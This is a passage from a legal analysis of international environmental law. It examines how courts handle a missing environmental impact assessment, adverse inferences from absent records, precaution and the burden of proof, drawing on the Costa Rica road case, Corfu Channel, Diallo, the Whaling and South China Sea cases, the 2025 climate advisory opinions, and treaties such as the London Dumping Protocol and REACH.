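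A small share of the total sediment could still have mattered in a particular place, and Nicaragua's strongest example was the Lower San Juan. The parties broadly agreed that if this branch received 10 per cent of the river's water, it would receive about 16 per cent of the suspended sediment and 20 per cent of the coarse sediment. The branch could not carry any more sediment away, so coarse sediment settled on the bed. On Nicaragua's highest estimate, between 40,000 and 50,000 tonnes of sediment from the road would have entered the branch each year. Nicaragua said it had to dredge most of this to keep the channel open.

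The Court wanted measurements, and Nicaragua had very few. Nicaragua had no direct evidence that the bed had changed or that navigation had become more difficult since construction began. It had not shown that its dredging had increased, and the dredging had started before the road. There was also no evidence that sediment from the road settled more readily than other sediment, so the road could account for at most 2 per cent of what Nicaragua removed from the Lower San Juan. Nicaragua also complained of "huge" deltas along the Costa Rican bank. The Court accepted that the road was adding sediment to deltas there, but satellite images showed that at least two of them were older than the road. The Court was also not persuaded that the deltas significantly obstructed the river.

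Nicaragua explained the lack of sampling by saying that nobody knew how much sediment the river had carried before the road, so there was nothing to compare new samples with. This is the same difficulty as in the dead fish example, and an EIA might have removed it. But Nicaragua was in a much better position than most neighbours, because it owned the river. As Costa Rica pointed out, it could have taken samples upstream and downstream of the works. A Nicaraguan institute had measured the river in 2011, before Costa Rica had built most of the road, and again in 2012, during construction. The Court compared the two sets of measurements and found no significant effect from the road. The 2011 figures were not a perfect baseline, but they make it hard to blame the gap in the evidence entirely on Costa Rica.

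The evidence of ecological harm was even weaker. Both parties agreed that nobody had studied whether the fish in the San Juan were vulnerable to high levels of sediment. During the hearings, Nicaragua stopped arguing that the road had harmed the river's ecosystem and argued instead that it might. It relied partly on Costa Rica's own studies, which came too late to count as an EIA. These had found poorer water quality downstream of the road in small streams that flow into the San Juan. The Court accepted that the road had affected these streams, but was not persuaded that the results applied to a river nearly 300 metres wide.

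Costa Rica had no more success in proving that the dredging had harmed its wetland or significantly reduced the flow of the Colorado.

### What Nicaragua obtained

The Court dismissed Nicaragua's claim that Costa Rica had breached its substantive obligations under customary law, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Costa Rica had breached a duty under general international law, but the Court classified that duty as procedural. This fits awkwardly with the Court's earlier description of the check for risk, and any EIA that follows, as part of exercising due diligence to prevent harm. If the duty of prevention concerns conduct, a state that builds a risky road without checking for risk would seem to breach it whether or not the river is harmed. Donoghue therefore sees little use in separating procedural from substantive obligations. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental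 Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, finds that an ambiguity about the link between procedural duties and due diligence carried over from *Pulp Mills* into the 2015 cases.

The classification affected the remedy, as it had for Argentina. The International Court of Justice declared that Costa Rica had violated its obligation to carry out an EIA, and held that this declaration was appropriate satisfaction. It refused Nicaragua's request for an order to end any continuing wrongful acts, because it thought the missing EIA was not affecting Nicaragua's rights and was unlikely to do so later. It refused to make Costa Rica restore the land or pay compensation, since Nicaragua had not proved any material injury. It also refused to forbid further development in the area without an EIA, because the duty covers only activities that risk significant transboundary harm,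 and there was no reason to suppose that Costa Rica would ignore the judgment. But it said it expected Costa Rica to continue the repairs it had begun.

By contrast, Nicaragua had to pay for the damage it did on Costa Rican land, although Dugard (2018) dissented from both the reasoning and the amount of the environmental award.

Nicaragua had also suggested that the Court appoint an expert or a committee to evaluate the extent of the harm and trace its causes. The Court saw no need to consider this, because Nicaragua had failed to prove significant harm. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since causation was one of the things Nicaragua had been unable to prove. But Nicaragua could have done the expert's work itself, at least in the river.

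In some forty paragraphs on harm, the Court never counted the missing EIA as evidence that the road had damaged the river, or created even a rebuttable presumption of harm. The two findings are consistent, because a road can be risky when a state plans it and still do little damage. The EIA duty required Costa Rica to investigate the risk in 2010, but the claim of harm depended on what had happened to the river since then.

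A rebuttable presumption would have required Costa Rica to prove that the road had caused no significant harm. Costa Rica would probably still have won on the quantity of sediment, since even by Nicaragua's figures the road contributed less than 2 per cent. It might have had more difficulty proving that the road had not significantly harmed the fish, because nobody had studied them.

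## Can missing records count against a state?

When Costa Rica could not produce an EIA for its road, the Court declared a breach and drew no other conclusion from the EIA's absence. A missing document can have stronger effects. In the example of the dead fish, suppose A had a duty to assess its factory and has no assessment to show. The table lists the possible effects from weakest to strongest.

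| Effect | What follows if A has no assessment | Have international courts accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A has violated its duty to assess, but B's claim about the fish is no stronger | Yes |
| Adverse inference | The judges may count the gap as one piece of evidence that the waste killed the fish | Yes, but they use it cautiously |
| Rebuttable presumption | The judges must assume that the waste killed the fish until A disproves it | Only something close to it, for procedures that officials had to follow |
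| Reversed burden of proof | A must prove the waste harmless, whether or not it made an assessment | Not for environmental harm |

The judges may draw an adverse inference but still decide that the missing assessment means little, and B still loses if the rest of its evidence is weak. Under a rebuttable presumption, once B shows that the assessment is missing, the judges must decide the point in B's favour unless A disproves it.

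### The minefield off Albania

The leading case on inference is about naval mines. On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, along a route that the British navy had earlier swept for mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing the *Saumarez*. By the British count, 44 men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same place.

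The United Kingdom could not prove who had laid the mines. It first suggested Albania, which had no navy, and then focused on two Yugoslav ships. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto those ships, but the judges wanted more certainty for such a serious charge. The United Kingdom was left arguing that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them, and should have warned the British ships, but most of the evidence of what Albania knew was in Albania.

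The International Court of Justice held in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) that a state's control over its territory neither shifts the burden of proof nor shows that the state knew what happened there. But such control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, so the Court allowed the victim, in this case the United Kingdom, "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

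The Court relied partly on what Albania had failed to do. Albania did not warn shipping about the minefield, even after the British had found it. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not. Albania sent the United Nations two telegrams protesting against the British minesweepers, but did not object in either one to anyone having mined its waters. The judges thought this was hard to reconcile with ignorance, but would make sense if Albania had known about the mines and wanted to keep the minelaying secret.

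Judge Zoričić disagreed, pointing out that Albania's new government had no experience of international practice, so its behaviour proved little. This is convincing on the missing inquiry, which an innocent but disorganized government might also have neglected. It is less convincing on the telegrams, because even an inexperienced government would probably object to strangers mining its coast. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* doubts that a court can hold a state responsible on indirect evidence at all. If Krylov were right, a state could hide almost any wrongful act by committing it on its own territory and saying nothing.

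The Court had better evidence than Albania's silence, which would probably not have been enough on its own. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards two British cruisers that May. The Court's experts calculated that the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in the area, at times only about 500 metres from the shore. They also tested a lookout post at a monastery by sending a small, blacked-out motor ship past it on a moonless night. Observers heard the engine from 1,800 metres away. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held by eleven votes to five that Albania was responsible and owed compensation.

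The United Kingdom had also tried to collect evidence itself. Its minesweepers entered Albanian waters in November against Albania's wishes, and it later argued that it had needed to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court held unanimously that this violated Albania's sovereignty. It reasoned that only the most powerful states could use such a right of intervention. A state that may not search its neighbour's territory therefore depends heavily on what judges are willing to infer.

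### When a state refuses to hand over a document

The United Kingdom withheld evidence in the same case. Albania complained that the warships had come to intimidate it and to spy on its defences. The commander of the *Volage* had reported studying the Albanian coast "with reference to XCU", a set of naval orders. When the Court asked for the orders, the British agent refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about them.

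The Court had made its request under Article 49 of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945). This article allows it to call on the parties for any document or explanation, even before the hearings begin, and adds that "Formal note shall be taken of any refusal." It sets no penalty for a refusal and does not require the judges to infer anything from one. The Court is free not to make a request, and the article does not help if the document was never written.

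In this case the Court drew no adverse inference from the refusal, saying it could not reach conclusions different from those the actual events supported. The ships' guns had been in their normal peacetime position, and the crews had not opened fire even after two ships hit mines. The British agent said the orders dealt only with what to do if someone fired from the coast. The Court found, by fourteen votes to two, that the ships' passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

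The Court held Albania's silence against it but did not do the same when the United Kingdom refused to produce its naval orders. This difference is partly defensible. Any navy would want to keep its orders secret, whether or not they were incriminating, so the refusal revealed little about their content. The Court also had independent evidence of how the ships had behaved. But Albania's complaint was partly about the purpose of the voyage, which the orders might have shown better than the position of the guns did. The Court should at least have given no weight to the British agent's description of documents that neither Albania nor the judges could read.

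The Statute makes a compromise difficult. Article 46 lets the Court close a hearing to the public, but Article 43 requires that the other party receive a copy of every document produced. A closed hearing is therefore of little use to a state that mainly wants to keep a document from its opponent.

### Records that officials should have kept

The Court went further in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean who had founded an import-export company in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He was trying to recover debts that he believed the state and others owed his companies. In October 1995 the prime minister ordered his expulsion. Officials arrested him on 5 November, released him on 10 January 1996 and expelled him at the end of that month. Guinea said that he had spent all 66 days up to 10 January in detention. The Congo said that it had freed him after two days and arrested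 him again in January.

In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), decided seven months after *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice repeated that a party must normally prove the facts it alleges, but added that the rule is not absolute. A state that complains that an authority denied someone a procedural guarantee generally need not "prove the negative fact which it is asserting" (paragraph 55). An authority that followed the procedure can usually show this from its own documents.

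The Court set two limits on this reasoning. Officials do not normally document everything they are required to do, and time may have passed since the events. Judges therefore cannot infer a breach every time an authority has no records to show them.

Missing records led the Court to decide several points against the Congo. The case file contained a note committing Diallo to detention on 5 November and another releasing him on 10 January. The Court found it hard to understand why, if he had been released and rearrested between those dates, the Congo had no record of it. It concluded that he had been detained for the full 66 days. The Congo also had no evidence that officials had reviewed his detention every 48 hours, as its own law required, or had told him why they were arresting him. At the hearings in April 2010, it claimed for the first time that officials had told him orally that he could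 seek help from Guinea's consulate, but the Court did not accept this.

Guinea received no such help with its claims that guards had threatened to kill Diallo and that officials had rearrested him on 14 January. It offered no evidence for either and lost on both. That outcome makes sense for the threats, because guards do not usually record threatening a prisoner. It makes sense less clearly for the arrest, which should have left a record, but Guinea had weakened that claim by giving a different date in its written pleadings.

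For facts of this kind, the Court's approach works much like a rebuttable presumption, although the Court did not call it one. It said instead that "neither party is alone in bearing the burden of proof". The Court had rejected a similar-sounding argument by Argentina in *Pulp Mills*, that the burden fell equally on both states, but the two rulings are compatible because they concern different kinds of fact. Congolese officials knew whether they had released Diallo, and a release normally leaves a record. Uruguay could not have had a record showing for certain what caused an algal bloom. In the dead fish example, the reasoning in *Diallo* would help B prove that A had made no assessment, but not what killed the fish.

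### The studies that Japan could not show

Japan's missing studies counted against its Antarctic whaling programme, JARPA II. Article VIII of the international whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan relied on it for the programme from 2005. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*, Japan issued permits for up to 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was not really for science.

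In 2014 the Court accepted that Japan's whaling programme could broadly count as scientific research. It then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. One would expect researchers planning to kill so many whales to have checked whether they could kill fewer, or get the same data without killing any. According to its press release, the Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods were feasible or practicable, either when it set the sample sizes or in later years.

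Japan also explained its sample sizes poorly. According to the extract from the judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2015), Japan's previous programme had aimed for about 400 minke whales a season in its last years. JARPA II roughly doubled that target and added the other two species. Some evidence suggested that a far smaller sample was possible, and "Japan does not explain why this was not done", according to the judgment, as quoted in Eco-Business' *Whaling in the Antarctic*.

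ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* quotes the Court's conclusion that "the evidence does not establish" that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable. Japan therefore lost because nobody had shown that the programme was reasonable. If the burden had been strictly on Australia, the Court would probably have asked whether Australia had shown the programme to be unreasonable. This looks like a reversed burden of proof, but a more modest explanation is that Japan was relying on an exception for science and so had to show that its programme qualified.

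The Court had to infer little from the missing studies, because failing to consider the alternatives would already be a serious fault in the design. It did not have to infer anything about harm to whale stocks, which would have been a much larger step.

The judgment did affect what Japan wrote down. The Fisheries Agency of Japan later listed the Court's criticisms beside its responses in a new programme, NEWREP-A. The agency said it had examined non-lethal methods, such as using DNA from biopsy samples to work out a whale's age, and had clear grounds for the overall sample size. Such a ruling can make a government document its reasons, but the government may still write them to justify a decision it has already made.

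### China's unseen assessment

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), five arbitrators heard a claim by the Philippines against China under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part. Since the end of 2013, it had built about 12.8 million square metres of land on seven coral reefs, using dredged coral, rock and sand. China said it had carried out environmental studies, but it never produced an adequate one.

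Article 206 of the convention applies when a state has reasonable grounds for believing that its plans may cause significant and harmful changes to the sea. The state must then assess the effects, as far as practicable, and communicate the results. The arbitrators held that China could not reasonably have doubted that a project of this size might cause such changes.

Chinese officials had repeatedly said that they had carried out thorough studies. The arbitrators asked China for a copy of any EIA and received nothing. The arbitrators, their experts and the Philippines also searched for one, but found only a statement and a report from China's State Oceanic Administration, both of which fell short of what China's own EIA law required. The arbitrators cited the ICJ, which had not accepted Costa Rica's assertion that it had carried out a preliminary assessment as evidence that it had done so.

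Even so, the arbitrators declined to find that China had made no EIA, because its officials and scientists had repeatedly insisted that they had done one. They instead found a breach of Article 206 because, even if China had an EIA, it had not communicated it.

The tribunal was more cautious than it needed to be. By the reasoning in *Diallo*, a government that claims to have a recent written study should normally be able to produce it. China's absence makes its silence harder to interpret, since a state that rejects the proceedings may ignore a tribunal's letters whether or not it has the study. But the tribunal noted that China had found other ways to make its views known and could have done the same with an EIA. Its failure to do so would have supported a finding that no adequate EIA existed.

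In *Assessing Environmental Impact and the Duty to Cooperate*, Scanlon and Beckman (2018) agree with the outcome but criticize the reasoning. Article 205 requires a state to publish its results or provide them to the competent international organizations. Neither it nor Article 206 requires the state to send them to a tribunal, so the unanswered request should not have counted towards a breach. The arbitrators also did not identify a competent organization or consider whether China had published an EIA. Scanlon and Beckman are right about the text, but the failed searches were fairly good evidence that China had not published one.

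The arbitrators found damage without the missing EIA. They relied on independent experts, who cited a study of satellite images showing that construction had directly destroyed up to 60 per cent of the shallow habitat at the seven reefs.

### What would an innocent state have done?

A missing record is stronger evidence against a state the more likely an innocent state would be to have it and produce it. For example, Congolese law required the government to consult its National Immigration Board before expelling Diallo. The Congo did not dispute that it had failed to do so, and the Court found this confirmed by the expulsion order, which did not mention the Board's opinion. The omission was informative because every other expulsion order in the case file mentioned the Board's opinion, which showed that officials normally included it.

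A court could make the same comparison in the dead fish example. If A had assessed every other factory on the river, the judges might suspect that it skipped this one because it expected a bad result. If A had never assessed any factory, they could infer only that its environmental ministry was weak. Either way, the missing assessment would mainly be evidence of what A knew or feared, rather than of how poisonous the factory's waste was.

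A document that a state withholds without good reason can be stronger evidence against it than one it never made. This gives states a reason not to investigate. A state that studies its factory, finds a danger and hides the report risks an adverse inference about the harm, while a state that never does the study may risk only a declaration that it should have.

A rebuttable presumption of harm would reduce that advantage. The best justification for one is that A's breach deprived B of the evidence it needed, which can be true even if most projects without an assessment turn out to be harmless. The Court reasoned similarly in its 2018 wetland award, but only about the amount of damage, not its cause.

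## Have later opinions given precaution more force?

Since 2010, international courts have held that a careful state must respond to plausible signs of danger, and in 2025 the ICJ added that a state must seek out the science it needs to judge them. These rulings make it easier to show that a state was careless, so a state now runs a greater legal risk if it avoids studying a factory's risks to prevent a damaging report. But none of these courts has held that precaution reverses the burden of proof in a dispute between states.

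Most of the new statements come from advisory opinions, in which judges answer a legal question from an international body instead of deciding a dispute. ICLRC's *Review of States' Positions Within Advisory Proceedings on Climate* (2025) notes that the ICJ's advisory opinions are not legally binding. They still matter because other courts quote them and the ICJ may apply the same reasoning in its next judgment. But they are a poor test of the burden of proof, because no state wins or loses an advisory case on the facts.

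### Plausible signs of danger on the seabed

The first of these opinions, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), came less than ten months after *Pulp Mills*. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a state to sponsor it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsoring state must do and when it must pay for damage.

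The Authority's regulations already required sponsoring states to apply Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, so precaution was binding wherever the regulations applied. In paragraph 131 the Chamber went further and held that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's general duty of due diligence. If there are "plausible indications of potential risks", the state must take appropriate preventive measures even when the evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient. A state that disregards those risks has not exercised due diligence.

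This changes what a claimant has to prove. In the example of the factory's new bleaching compound, B cannot prove that the compound is harmful. If the Chamber's reasoning also applies to rivers, B can instead try to prove that A knew about the few studies linking the compound to deformed larvae and did nothing. A's own correspondence might be enough to prove this. B would still have the burden of proof, but the fact it had to prove would be much easier to establish.

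The Chamber did not explain how strong an indication must be to count as plausible, so A could argue that two small studies are too few. It also left some doubt about how serious the danger must be. The Chamber pointed out that Principle 15 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, but paragraph 131 refers simply to potential risks.

The Chamber also saw "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law" and cited paragraph 164 of *Pulp Mills* in support. It read that paragraph generously, because the ruling there was about the interpretation of one treaty.

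The ITLOS Chamber held that a sponsoring state has to pay compensation only if it failed in its own duties and this failure caused the damage. The causal link "cannot be presumed and must be proven". The Chamber rejected some participants' proposals for strict liability, under which a state pays even if it was careful, and for making the sponsor cover whatever the mining company could not pay. It used precaution to decide how a state should behave, but not to decide what had caused the damage.

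The mining rules offer claimants more practical help. Companies and sponsoring states must co-operate with the Authority on monitoring programmes that compare zones used to measure the effects of mining with zones kept for preservation. The comparison shows what the mining has changed. B had no such monitoring for its river, and Nicaragua had very little for the San Juan.

### Human rights and a small river

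The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the human rights treaties of the Americas, adopted a similar test in a 2017 advisory opinion. It held that governments must act with precaution to protect the rights to life and personal integrity where there are plausible indications that an activity could do serious or irreversible environmental damage. It also expected more of an EIA than the ICJ had in *Pulp Mills*. For example, an independent body must carry out the study under the state's supervision and include cumulative effects.

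In its second opinion, issued in July 2025 on the climate emergency, the court called for an enhanced standard of due diligence. Both opinions concern what governments owe to people. They give a state's lawyers useful arguments about what careful conduct involves, but they do not determine which of two states must prove its case before the ICJ. Another regional opinion may follow, since the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights still had a climate request before it in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

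The ICJ's 2022 judgment on the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile, binds both states but did little to strengthen precaution. Chile complained that Bolivia had planned or carried out works near the springs without notifying it. Chile argued that a state must share information about any possible effect on the river. The Court held that customary law requires notification and consultation only when a planned activity poses a risk of significant harm to the other state. It rejected Chile's claim because Chile had not shown, or even alleged, such a risk.

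The result seems right for works this minor. The rule is harder on a neighbour that faces a real danger. The neighbour may need the plans to show that a risk exists, but the state holding them can say there is no risk and therefore no duty to send them. The judgment left the burden of proving the risk on the claimant, as before.

### What the climate opinions expect of a careful state

ITLOS gave the first advisory opinion on climate change in May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. It treated greenhouse gas emissions as marine pollution and said states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence in preventing it, but it did not reverse the burden of proof.

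The ICJ followed with its opinion on 23 July 2025, after hearings with 96 states and 12 international organizations. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion and published it as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Some states had argued that the customary duty of prevention covers only direct cross-border harm, such as smoke drifting across a border. The Court disagreed and applied the duty to the climate. Paragraphs 274 to 300 explain what the duty requires.

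The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. States must consider the probability and severity of the harm together, including in the long term, and must take more care the greater these are. A small chance of poisoning a city's water supply could therefore require more care than the near-certain loss of a few fish.

States must also assess cumulative effects. On this reasoning, a government planning a mill like Orion would have to consider what even a small addition of phosphorus might do to a river that already has high levels of it.

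The most useful addition for a claimant is states' duty, in paragraph 283, to "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. A government that never looked can no longer rely on its ignorance, unless it lacked the resources to find or use the information. This reduces the advantage of not investigating but does not remove it. If A never studied its factory's waste, B can argue that A was careless, but B still does not know what killed the fish.

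Under paragraph 300, whether a risk exists and what care it requires "should be determined objectively", so a state's sincere belief that its project is safe is not enough either.

A court may also look at current international standards, including non-binding ones such as recommended technical practices, to decide what counts as careful. This gives such documents more weight than they had in *Pulp Mills*. Harrison observes in *The International Court of Justice's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that the Court turned non-binding decisions of the climate conferences into binding commitments when it interpreted the Paris Agreement, and seemed to ignore how political those negotiations are. Governments may become more guarded about voluntary texts if a court can later use them to judge diligence.

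### How much of this is precaution?

Only two paragraphs, 293 and 294, deal directly with precaution in the duty of prevention. The ICJ wrote that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty, and quoted the Seabed Chamber's passage on plausible indications of risk. It concluded that precaution, "where applicable, guides States" in working out what the duty requires.

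The Court chose the cautious word "guides". It classed precaution among the principles that help judges interpret and apply other rules, and did not declare it a separate customary duty. It also wrote "approach or principle" throughout, which avoided the old argument over which term to use. But precaution can still decide a case because it helps define due diligence, and a state that ignores plausible signs of danger breaches the duty of prevention. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois had worried that precaution might never regulate how states behave, a concern the 2025 opinion largely resolves.

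Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, welcomes the treatment of precaution as thorough and careful. It is thorough if one counts the rest of the opinion, such as the discussion of the climate treaties. The two paragraphs themselves are thin, because they do not define "plausible indication" or reconcile Principle 15 with the Chamber's looser wording. Judge Hilary Charlesworth wrote separately to clarify the role of precaution and connect it to EIAs.

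The Court's strictest language rests on established risk rather than precaution. It called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because the risk is "indisputably established" and threatens every state. Before the hearings, the judges met scientists who have written or are writing reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and they relied on its reports as the best available science. Nobody had provided a similarly authoritative summary of the evidence for the river at Fray Bentos. A state that wants the same standard for a poorly understood chemical could not show that the risk is beyond dispute, so it would have to argue from the severity of the possible harm.

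### Assessing a risk that every state contributes to

The Court described the duty to carry out an EIA as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". A state therefore has some freedom in how it assesses those risks. It may assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities at once, but it should also require EIAs, using the best available science, for "particularly significant" individual projects.

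The opinion does not say how large a project must be to count as particularly significant, and it repeats the rule that each state decides what an EIA must contain. McIntyre's complaint that the duty has no minimum content therefore still has force, but the Court did mention that an EIA may have to cover a project's downstream effects. For an oil field, these include the burning of the oil. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland insisted on this in a joint declaration, which Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* quotes: "Fossil fuels are produced in order to be burned". In their view, governments must take the burning into account when they license or subsidize production.

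### Breach without proof of harm

The climate opinion may have changed the law most where a state has been careless but nobody can prove damage. In the 2015 road case, Nicaragua won only on the missing environmental impact assessment, because it had not proved significant harm. The Court stated in paragraph 433 of its 2025 climate opinion that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not".

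Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, argues in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that this clears up a confusion in the earlier cases. She writes that a breach of the duty of prevention never required harm to occur, because the duty is to prevent harm. A state that fails to assess a risk could therefore breach the duty of prevention as well as a procedural rule.

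This is the better view of what prevention means, and it fits what the Court said about due diligence in *Pulp Mills*, but the opinion supports it less clearly than Brunnée suggests. The Court called procedural obligations "distinct" from the duty to take substantive measures, and repeated that states must answer for the two separately. In paragraph 429 it also described the wrongful acts as those "causing significant harm to the climate system". A respondent would certainly quote that wording, though it may only reflect the General Assembly's question, which asked about states that had caused such harm.

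If Brunnée is right, Nicaragua could have won a finding that Costa Rica breached the duty of prevention without having to measure any sediment. It might also have had a stronger claim to an order against Costa Rica. Brunnée points out that the obligations to stop a wrongful act and not repeat it apply even without harm. In 2015 the ICJ refused such an order because the missing EIA was no longer affecting Nicaragua's rights. A continuing failure to control a risky road would be harder to treat as finished.

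Nicaragua would still have received no compensation. To receive it, a state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its own injury, according to the text published by the UN General Assembly. In the climate case, the Court held that causation "cannot be presumed", rejecting some participants' request that it presume such a link. It also rejected the argument of others that nobody could ever prove the link because so many states emit greenhouse gases.

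The Court divided causation into two parts. A claimant must first link an event such as a heatwave or flood to climate change, which scientists can often do. It must then show how far a particular state, or group of states, is responsible for the damage, which depends on the facts of each claim. The Court thought its existing test flexible enough for this, and noted that scientists can calculate each country's total contribution to emissions. But that total does not show how much of one island's flood damage came from one government's failure to regulate. The Court had a clear opportunity to adopt a presumption that would have made the respondent disprove the link, but it did not.

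### Disagreement about the effect

The judges adopted the opinion's formal conclusions unanimously, but several wrote separately. The Court had said that the special position of vulnerable states bears on the underlying obligations, and that these states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as any other injured state. Judge Yusuf objected to this reading of the question about legal consequences, and Papadaki (2026) also doubts that it follows what the General Assembly had asked. The opinion strongly stated what other states owe, but it did not make remedies easier for small islands to obtain.

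A commentary from Columbia Law School finds that the opinion states its principles in broad, abstract terms and skips the most controversial issues. Lang and Koecke think that people who celebrate it as a major victory for climate justice overstate what an advisory opinion can do. Both criticisms are fair on compensation, which the Court left to future cases. They are less persuasive on the duty to investigate, because a claimant can check whether a government commissioned any research before it approved a project.

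### One sentence about the burden of proof

In one passage, paragraph 315, the ICJ did put a burden on the state whose conduct is in question. A state that has not joined one or more of the three main climate treaties may meet its customary obligations by co-operating in a way equivalent to what the treaties require. If it does not, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with customary law. Foster wonders whether the Court was signalling a possible reversal of the usual burden of proof.

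Taken literally, the passage does reverse the burden of proof, but the reversal has little to do with precaution. It applies when a state chooses to stay outside the treaties and not to co-operate in an equivalent way, even if the science is certain. It also concerns the state's own policies, which that state can document most easily, just as the Congo in *Diallo* was best placed to show what its officials had done.

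A more modest reading is that the climate treaties give their members a ready way to show that they have been careful, while a state outside them has to find other evidence. The Court had just said that full compliance with the treaties "suggests" that a state substantially complies with customary law too. Judge Nolte's declaration helps explain why the treaties should have this role: they let states co-ordinate on a problem where each government's action may depend on what the others will do.

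The modest reading is easier to defend, because a state is free not to join a treaty, and the Court insisted that customary obligations are the same for members and non-members. If non-members automatically lost whenever the evidence was unclear, the treaties would in effect bind states that had never accepted them. But the words "full burden" fit the literal reading better, and the Court did not explain them.

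The United States could be affected because, as Foster notes, customary law still binds it after it leaves the Paris Agreement. If an island state found a court with jurisdiction, and the United States had to prove that its climate policies were adequate but could not, the island would have established a breach. To recover the cost of a ruined harbour, the island would still have to prove that the breach caused the damage.

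## Which treaties make the party that wants to act justify itself first?

In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay argued that only an express treaty provision could reverse the burden of proof. Several treaties come close to doing this by forbidding an activity until whoever proposes it has studied the risks, so a gap in the evidence can stop the project. But these rules govern permission to act, and do not determine who loses in court when nobody can tell whether the activity did harm.

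Suppose a treaty between A and B had banned any factory on their river until its owner had shown A's environment ministry that the waste was safe. If the owner had no study, the ministry would have to refuse the licence. If it granted the licence anyway and the fish died, B could easily prove that A had broken the treaty. But to recover the value of the fish, B would still have to prove that the waste killed them.

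### Bans that lift only with evidence

The strictest of these treaties concerns dumping waste at sea. A 1972 convention listed the wastes that states could not dump and allowed the rest with a permit. Article 4 of the *London Dumping Protocol* (1996) instead requires states to prohibit the dumping of any waste "with the exception of those listed in Annex 1". The original list, which the parties have since amended, had seven entries, including dredged mud, sewage sludge, fish waste and old ships. If a new industrial chemical is not on the list, states must prohibit dumping it, even if nobody has evidence that it is harmful.

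A listed waste still needs a permit from a national authority. The applicant must show that it has considered reusing, recycling or treating the waste, and the authority must refuse if one of these is practical without undue risk or disproportionate cost. Under Annex 2, a waste also "shall not be dumped" if it is "so poorly characterized that proper assessment cannot be made" of the harm it might do. A lack of data therefore counts against the applicant, whereas in the dispute over Costa Rica's road it counted against the state that complained.

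The weakness is that each state's own authority decides whether the description is good enough. Each state must send the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, an annual record of the permits it has issued. The protocol requires a body of the parties to evaluate states' reports on their laws and enforcement, but it doesn't require anyone to evaluate the permit records. If a state seems to fall short, the parties may offer "advice, assistance or co-operation". The protocol does not apply to warships and other vessels with sovereign immunity, although their governments must see that they act consistently with its purpose.

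The European Union applies a similar ban to companies through its chemicals regulation, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH. This is domestic law for businesses in the member states rather than an agreement between neighbouring states. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", substances "shall not be manufactured in the Community or placed on the market" unless a company has registered them where REACH requires it. REACH is based on the principle that manufacturers, importers and users must ensure that their chemicals do no harm, and it describes its provisions as "underpinned by the precautionary principle". If A were a member state, the maker of the factory's new bleaching compound would normally have to submit data on it before selling it there in quantity.

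The European Chemicals Agency checks only that a file is complete before it registers a chemical, and examines just some of the files in depth later. A company with no data therefore cannot register its chemical, while one with poor data may sell its chemical for years before anybody objects. Any rule that makes permission depend on a document has this problem to some degree, because a missing study is much easier to spot than a bad one. Under REACH, the agency can at least demand better data, but under the dumping protocol nobody outside the state that issued the permit can.

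### Assessments in proportion to the risk

The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) sets three grades of assessment for activities in Antarctica, where most are small and a complete ban would be excessive. If a state determines that an activity will have "less than a minor or transitory impact", the activity may go ahead at once. Otherwise the state must prepare an Initial Environmental Evaluation, detailed enough to show whether the impact may be more than minor or transitory. If it may be, the state must prepare a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation.

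The comprehensive evaluation must describe the environment before the activity begins, so that later changes can be measured against it. B had no such baseline for its river. The evaluation must also consider the option of not proceeding and identify gaps in knowledge.

The state circulates the draft evaluation to all the other parties and the public, who have 90 days to comment. It may not make a final decision until the parties' consultative meeting has had a chance to consider the draft, with advice from an environmental committee. This can delay the decision by no more than 15 months. The state must publish the final version at least 60 days before work starts. The committee cannot reject an evaluation, and the state that wants to build makes the final decision. Other states therefore have a right to be heard but no veto, much as the ICJ held for Argentina.

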